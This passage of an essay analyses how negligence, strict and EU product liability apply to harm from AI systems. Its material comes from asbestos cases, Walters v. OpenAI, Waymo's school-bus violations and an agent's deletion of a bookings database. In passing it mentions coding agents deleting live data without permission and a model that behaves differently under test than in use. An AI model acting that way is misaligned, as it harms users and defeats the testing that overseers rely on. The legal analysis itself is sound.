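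This is stricter than the superior-knowledge rule, which requires people to use what they actually know. A manufacturer has to answer for what an expert would know, even if nobody in the company knows it. Like Holly Smith's doctor, who didn't read her journals, it can't plead ignorance that it should have corrected.

Testing can also falsely reassure a company. In 1945 researchers examined insulation workers in naval shipyards, found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95 percent of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes at least ten to appear. When other researchers examined 1,522 insulation workers in the 1960s, they found signs of asbestosis in almost half. A developer could make the same mistake by watching an agent for an afternoon and then letting customers run it for months.

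Some dangers are unknowable when a product goes on sale. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), another asbestos case, the California Supreme Court's majority asked how anyone could warn of something unknowable, and allowed manufacturers to argue that the best science of the time could not have revealed the risk. But the test is what scientists knew or could have known, whatever the company believed. A company whose own tests wrongly suggested that a product was safe might have acted reasonably and so not been negligent, but under strict liability it would still have to pay for failing to warn of a danger that other scientists had already recognised.

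European law has a similar defence. Under the Product Liability Directive of 1985, makers of defective products are liable without proof of fault. They can avoid liability by proving that, when they put the product into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that this knowledge includes the most advanced in any field, as long as it was accessible.

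A new directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, keeps the defence but extends the relevant period for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for example through software updates. A developer that learns in March of a flaw in the model it released in January can't rely on what people knew in January if it can still change the model. National laws may differ, because the new directive allows countries to keep rules that deny manufacturers this defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old one.

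The defence is also less useful when a company knows of a danger but can't prevent it. In the English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients sued after catching hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The blood service knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but at first it had no screening test to identify which bags did. Mr Justice Burton held that the defence covers unknown dangers but not a known danger that nobody can detect in a particular item. By the same reasoning, a developer could not rely on the defence when a language model invents a fact, because every developer knows that models do this, even if none can predict which answer will be false.

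The way developers train AI models makes these rules harder to apply. Training adjusts billions of numbers rather than setting out a model's behaviour line by line, and engineers can't reliably tell from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation. In that sense, many failures are unforeseeable at release.

This gives developers only limited help, because they can also learn about a model by running it. Suppose that in one of every 100,000 tasks, an agent deletes live data without asking. A test of 1,000 tasks has only about a 1 percent chance of revealing the problem, but a test of 300,000 tasks has about a 95 percent chance. Under the Hand formula, a court would ask whether the longer test was worth its cost. Under the European defence, the cost might not matter, since a defect that an expensive test would have revealed was still discoverable. As AI agents get better at running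 and checking tests, long tests become cheaper, so the plea of ignorance gets weaker. The main exception is a model that behaves differently in tests than in use, because it might pass any number of them.

Any doctor could examine asbestos workers, but before an AI model's release, usually only the developer and the people it chooses can examine the model, and they may keep the results secret. If one company discovers a dangerous failure and tells nobody, a competitor whose model has the same problem can plausibly say that the knowledge was not accessible. For a newly trained model, "the state of scientific knowledge" may be only what its developer decided to find out. The duty to test in *Borel* therefore matters more for AI than it did for asbestos.

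### "Everyone does the same"

In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed the weather reports that had led other tugs to take shelter. The tugs' owners argued that hardly anyone in the business supplied radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit held them liable anyway.

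Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Some precautions, he added, are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The low cost of a suitable radio also mattered.

A comparable precaution for coding agents is a confirmation step before any permanent deletion. Railway already delayed deletions made through its dashboard, but not those made by direct command, so it could hardly argue that nobody had thought of the idea. Anthropic and Cursor could reasonably argue that requiring human approval for every ordinary command would make the agent useless. But few jobs require an agent to delete a storage volume, so confirming those deletions would take users very little time.

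*The T.J. Hooper* is harder to use when nobody has invented the missing precaution yet. Hand could point to other tugs with working radios, but a claimant who argues that a developer should have removed its model's tendency to make up facts can't point to a rival that has done so. The case stops an industry from using its own neglect of a cheap device as an excuse, but it doesn't require a company to solve an open research problem before it sells anything.

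### "Errors are inevitable, and we warned you"

Mark Walters hosts radio programmes about gun rights. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group to which both men had links. ChatGPT wrongly indicated that Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the decision at length.

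Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all because it knew the system would invent things. The court replied that this standard would amount to strict liability, since a developer would have to pay for every mistake "no matter the care it took". Walters also offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. OpenAI's expert called the company's efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading", and Walters didn't challenge this.

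The court was right that a developer can know some errors will happen without being careless, just as surgeons know that some operations will fail. But the decision is weak evidence that OpenAI took enough care, because only one side presented evidence on that question. An expert for Walters might have suggested an easy precaution, such as having the model decline to summarise a lawsuit filed after its training data ends. Even an industry-leading effort can be inadequate if, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, the whole industry has fallen behind. Goldman points out that OpenAI is so large that it practically sets its own industry standard and will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not.

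The court held that the accusation was not defamatory because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. ChatGPT had repeatedly warned him that it could be wrong, he knew from experience that it sometimes invented answers, and he worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that he also could not seek punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, because he had never asked OpenAI to correct the output.

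The warnings also helped protect Walters, because they made Riehl suspicious. If Riehl had believed the accusation and broadcast it, Walters would have been harmed by a mistake in a product whose warnings he had never seen. Warnings work best for people who can act on them. The judges in *Borel* discussed a polio vaccine that gave polio to about one person in a million. Its maker could reasonably sell it, but had to disclose the risk so that patients could decide whether to take it. Pedestrians don't get to make that choice about a robotaxi, and neither do people whose names come up in a stranger's chat.

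A general notice that a model can make mistakes also does little to help readers decide which answers to check. The majority in *Anderson* worried that if any warning were enough to avoid liability, manufacturers would rely on warnings too broad to be useful.

Better models may weaken this defence further. Users soon learn to check a model that invents something in one answer out of ten, but if it does so in only one out of 10,000, most users will never have noticed an invention. A reasonable reader might well then believe a false accusation despite the notice at the bottom of the screen. The better model would harm fewer people, but its developer would find it harder to argue that nobody should have believed it.

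### When the company already knows

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights to pick up or drop off children. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's robotaxis driving past stopped buses. According to Claims Journal, one car stopped briefly, then drove on while a pupil was crossing the street.

Federal regulators opened an inquiry in October 2025, and Waymo changed its software. By its own account, all the affected cars had the update by 17 November. But the district reported that violations had continued after software updates, with five in November and another on 1 December, as CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* describes. Tanya Topka, who ran NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo about 19 incidents that the district had documented. She asked whether Waymo had stopped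 driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo then announced a voluntary one. (The recall covered the software update that its cars already had.)

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents reported to the agency had happened after 17 November 2025.

Before the first reports, Waymo might have pleaded that it didn't know its cars would pass school buses, but that plea would have been weak because a careful developer would test this before letting its cars near a school. Once the reports arrived, Waymo could no longer plead ignorance for later incidents. It could still say that it had responded reasonably, but a court could compare its response with the alternatives, such as keeping its cars away from school routes for a couple of hours each day. After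 the violation on 1 December, Waymo also had reason to doubt that the update was enough.

None of this proves the update failed, since more incidents may have happened after it simply because more time had passed. If there were 10 violations in the three months before the update and 15 in the nine months after it, the monthly rate would have halved. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports that Waymo said it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026. This is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and not every violation leads to a citation.

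One incident shows why it matters to know the cause. On 12 January 2026, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It sent a question to a remote human assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus as well, and nobody was hurt. (The NTSB is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, and these findings are preliminary.)

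The car had asked a remote assistant the right question, so a better bus detector might not have prevented this violation. Waymo's excuse would then depend on how it trained its remote assistants, what they could see, and why one mistaken answer was enough to send the car past the bus. Waymo controlled all of these. The five other drivers wouldn't help its case, since they were breaking the same law.

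### What courts presume, and about what

A developer has less need to plead ignorance or incapacity if the claimant can't prove negligence. In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant has to show that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm, unless the accident itself is evidence of negligence. Proving this is hard when the developer holds most of the evidence.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive helps claimants without presuming fault. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant normally has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but a court must presume the product defective if any of these is true:

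- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court must also presume the causal link. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that whatever is presumed is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

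Presuming that a product was defective is different from presuming that its manufacturer was at fault. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose a household robot pours boiling water over its owner while making tea. A court could presume that the robot was defective. The manufacturer could rebut this by showing, for example, that the owner had tampered with the robot, but not by showing that its engineers had been careful, because their care has no bearing on whether the robot was safe. If the manufacturer lost, the court would have held it liable without deciding whether it was at fault.

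The directive also leaves out many AI failures. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes. PocketOS could not have claimed for the loss of its bookings database, and Walters could not have claimed for damage to his reputation. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers only products that go on the market after that date, so the old rules will still apply to earlier ones.

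A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have come closer to presuming fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it expected no agreement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Directive Executive Summary*, it covered fault-based claims, in which victims usually have to prove damage, fault and the link between them. Its main presumption would have helped only with proving the link. If a claimant proved that a hospital had failed to install a required update, for example, the court could have presumed that this failure led the AI system to misread a scan. The claimant would still have had to prove that the misreading caused the injury. But if a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose evidence, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The defendant could have rebutted this presumption of fault,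 which depended on withholding evidence rather than on the AI system's failure or capability.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that English contract, negligence and product liability law can already deal with harm from AI without a special regime, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). In Whittaker's summary, developers and companies that deploy AI are likely to be liable for what it does autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. The developer of a general-purpose model is usually unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of it, while someone who builds a narrow application on top of it is more likely to be liable.

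The statement accepts that proving causation may be a problem. The Law Gazette reports its warning that "liability gaps" may appear when autonomous systems make the decisions. English judges have sometimes relaxed the test, as in *Fairchild* (2002), where workers with an asbestos-related cancer could sue any employer that had materially increased their risk, even if they couldn't prove whose asbestos had caused the cancer. Strict product liability offers less help because, according to Whittaker, it currently covers AI in physical products such as robots but probably not pure software. The Law Commission plans to review this.

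| Rule | What a court presumes | What the claimant must still prove |
|---|---|---|
| California's section 1714.46 | Nothing, but one defence is barred | The whole case |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect, a causal link or both, in certain situations | Damage, and the facts that trigger the presumption |
| Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | A link between fault and the AI's output; also breach of duty if the defendant withheld evidence | Damage, that the output caused it, and usually fault |
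| English negligence law | Nothing special to AI | Duty, breach, causation and damage |

In *Borel*, the Fifth Circuit went further and wrote that each manufacturer must bear the burden of showing that its conduct was "proportionate to the scope of its duty". Read literally, this would require a developer to prove that it had tested enough. But the judges were upholding a verdict based on strict liability, and there was evidence that the manufacturers had done no relevant tests, so it made little difference who had the burden.

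### Would developers prefer not to know?

If knowledge makes a company liable, it may prefer to stay ignorant. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a new model has a flaw that would cause $20 million of harm. A $1 million test would certainly reveal the flaw, and fixing it would cost another $5 million. On average, testing and fixing any flaw costs $3.5 million, while not testing causes $10 million of harm, so the developer should test. Whether testing is in the developer's own interest depends on the liability rule.

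| Developer is liable for | Its expected cost if it tests and fixes | Its expected cost if it doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws it knew about | $3.5 million | Nothing |
| Flaws that reasonable tests would have revealed | $3.5 million | $10 million |
| All harmful flaws | $3.5 million | $10 million |

The objection therefore succeeds against a rule based only on actual knowledge. The usual reply, from *Borel*, is that a manufacturer has a duty to test and can't benefit from failing to do so. Ordinary people seem to agree, since Carro and Lagnado's participants judged a developer that never ran safety tests about as harshly as one that ignored the results.

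But this reply works only if claimants can show which test was missing. If they can show this in only one case in four, the developer's expected cost without testing falls from $10 million to $2.5 million, and it is again cheaper not to test. This problem may be serious for AI, because the people who best understand which tests are possible often work for the developers.

Test results can also hurt a company that tests responsibly. In *Anderson*, the claimant originally alleged that manufacturers had learned of the danger through scientific studies, and sought punitive damages. An engineer who finds a worrying result may therefore hesitate to write it down, even if the company would have to compensate victims either way.

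Lawmakers can reduce this fear by limiting how some safety work can be used against a company in court. Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent. Without such a rule, a company in Waymo's position might delay an update for fear of looking guilty. The rule helps a company less if it finds a flaw before an accident, because test results generally aren't kept out of court.

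A more ambitious idea is a safe harbour, which protects companies from liability if they follow an approved procedure. In 2025 a California bill, SB 813, proposed a rebuttable presumption against liability for developers of AI models certified by approved private organisations. This would give developers a reason to submit to tests, but less reason to run any that the certifier didn't require. According to NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards*, only a small minority of respondents to the US government's request for views on AI accountability discussed safe harbours, and some of them doubted that AI companies should have one.

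Penalising companies that hide evidence, as the EU directive does, only partly solves the problem, because a court can't order a developer to hand over the results of a test it never ran. The English position on general-purpose models may even reward ignorance, if a developer can avoid liability for medical uses by never testing the model on them. But a company that builds a medical application knows much more about how doctors will use it than the model's developer does, so it may be the right one to do the testing.

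### The case for strict liability

Strict liability avoids much of this difficulty because a victim doesn't have to prove what the developer knew or which test it should have run. A developer that invents a better test has a reason to use it, even if no judge has heard of the test. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum essay, argues that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent harm is fully responsible for it, regardless of fault. The company will then spend money on reducing harm instead of on procedures that make it look blameless.

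Under the essay's proposal, anyone who deploys an AI model would be liable for its actions as if they had taken those actions themselves. But the deployer may not always be the party best able to prevent the harm. If PocketOS counted as the deployer, it would have to pay its customers for the deletion, although Anthropic could more easily change how the model behaved and Railway could more easily delay the model's commands. Even if PocketOS could recover some of the money from them, someone would have to decide how much each company should pay, which would probably bring back questions about what each could have done.

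The essay also proposes that where a law depends on intent, courts should ask whether the AI had that intent, even if nobody at the company did. Courts would then have to decide what the AI intended instead of what the company knew, which is harder. Ayres and Balkin's objective standards avoid this problem.

Recalling its earlier decision to limit drug companies' liability, the California Supreme Court also cautioned that manufacturers might stop developing useful products if they had to pay for dangers nobody could have known about. Suppose an AI system for diagnosing rare diseases would bring patients $50 million of benefits and cause $20 million of unavoidable harm, but its developer could earn only $15 million from it. Strict liability would keep the system off the market unless hospitals could afford a higher price that covered the harm, even though patients would be better off with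 it overall. A negligence rule would let the developer sell the system, but the injured patients would get no compensation.

In practice, strict liability often still depends on what the defendant knew or could have known. In *Anderson*, Justice Stanley Mosk complained that in cases about warnings it had come to differ very little from negligence, because claimants had to show under either rule that the danger was at least knowable. The European defence based on scientific knowledge has a similar effect.

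Strict liability can also leave the public knowing less about how a company behaved. Borel's lawyers claimed negligence as well as strict liability, and their evidence showed that no manufacturer had ever tested the effect of its products on insulation workers. Anderson's lawyers went to trial on strict liability alone, so they did not have to prove that anyone had been careless.
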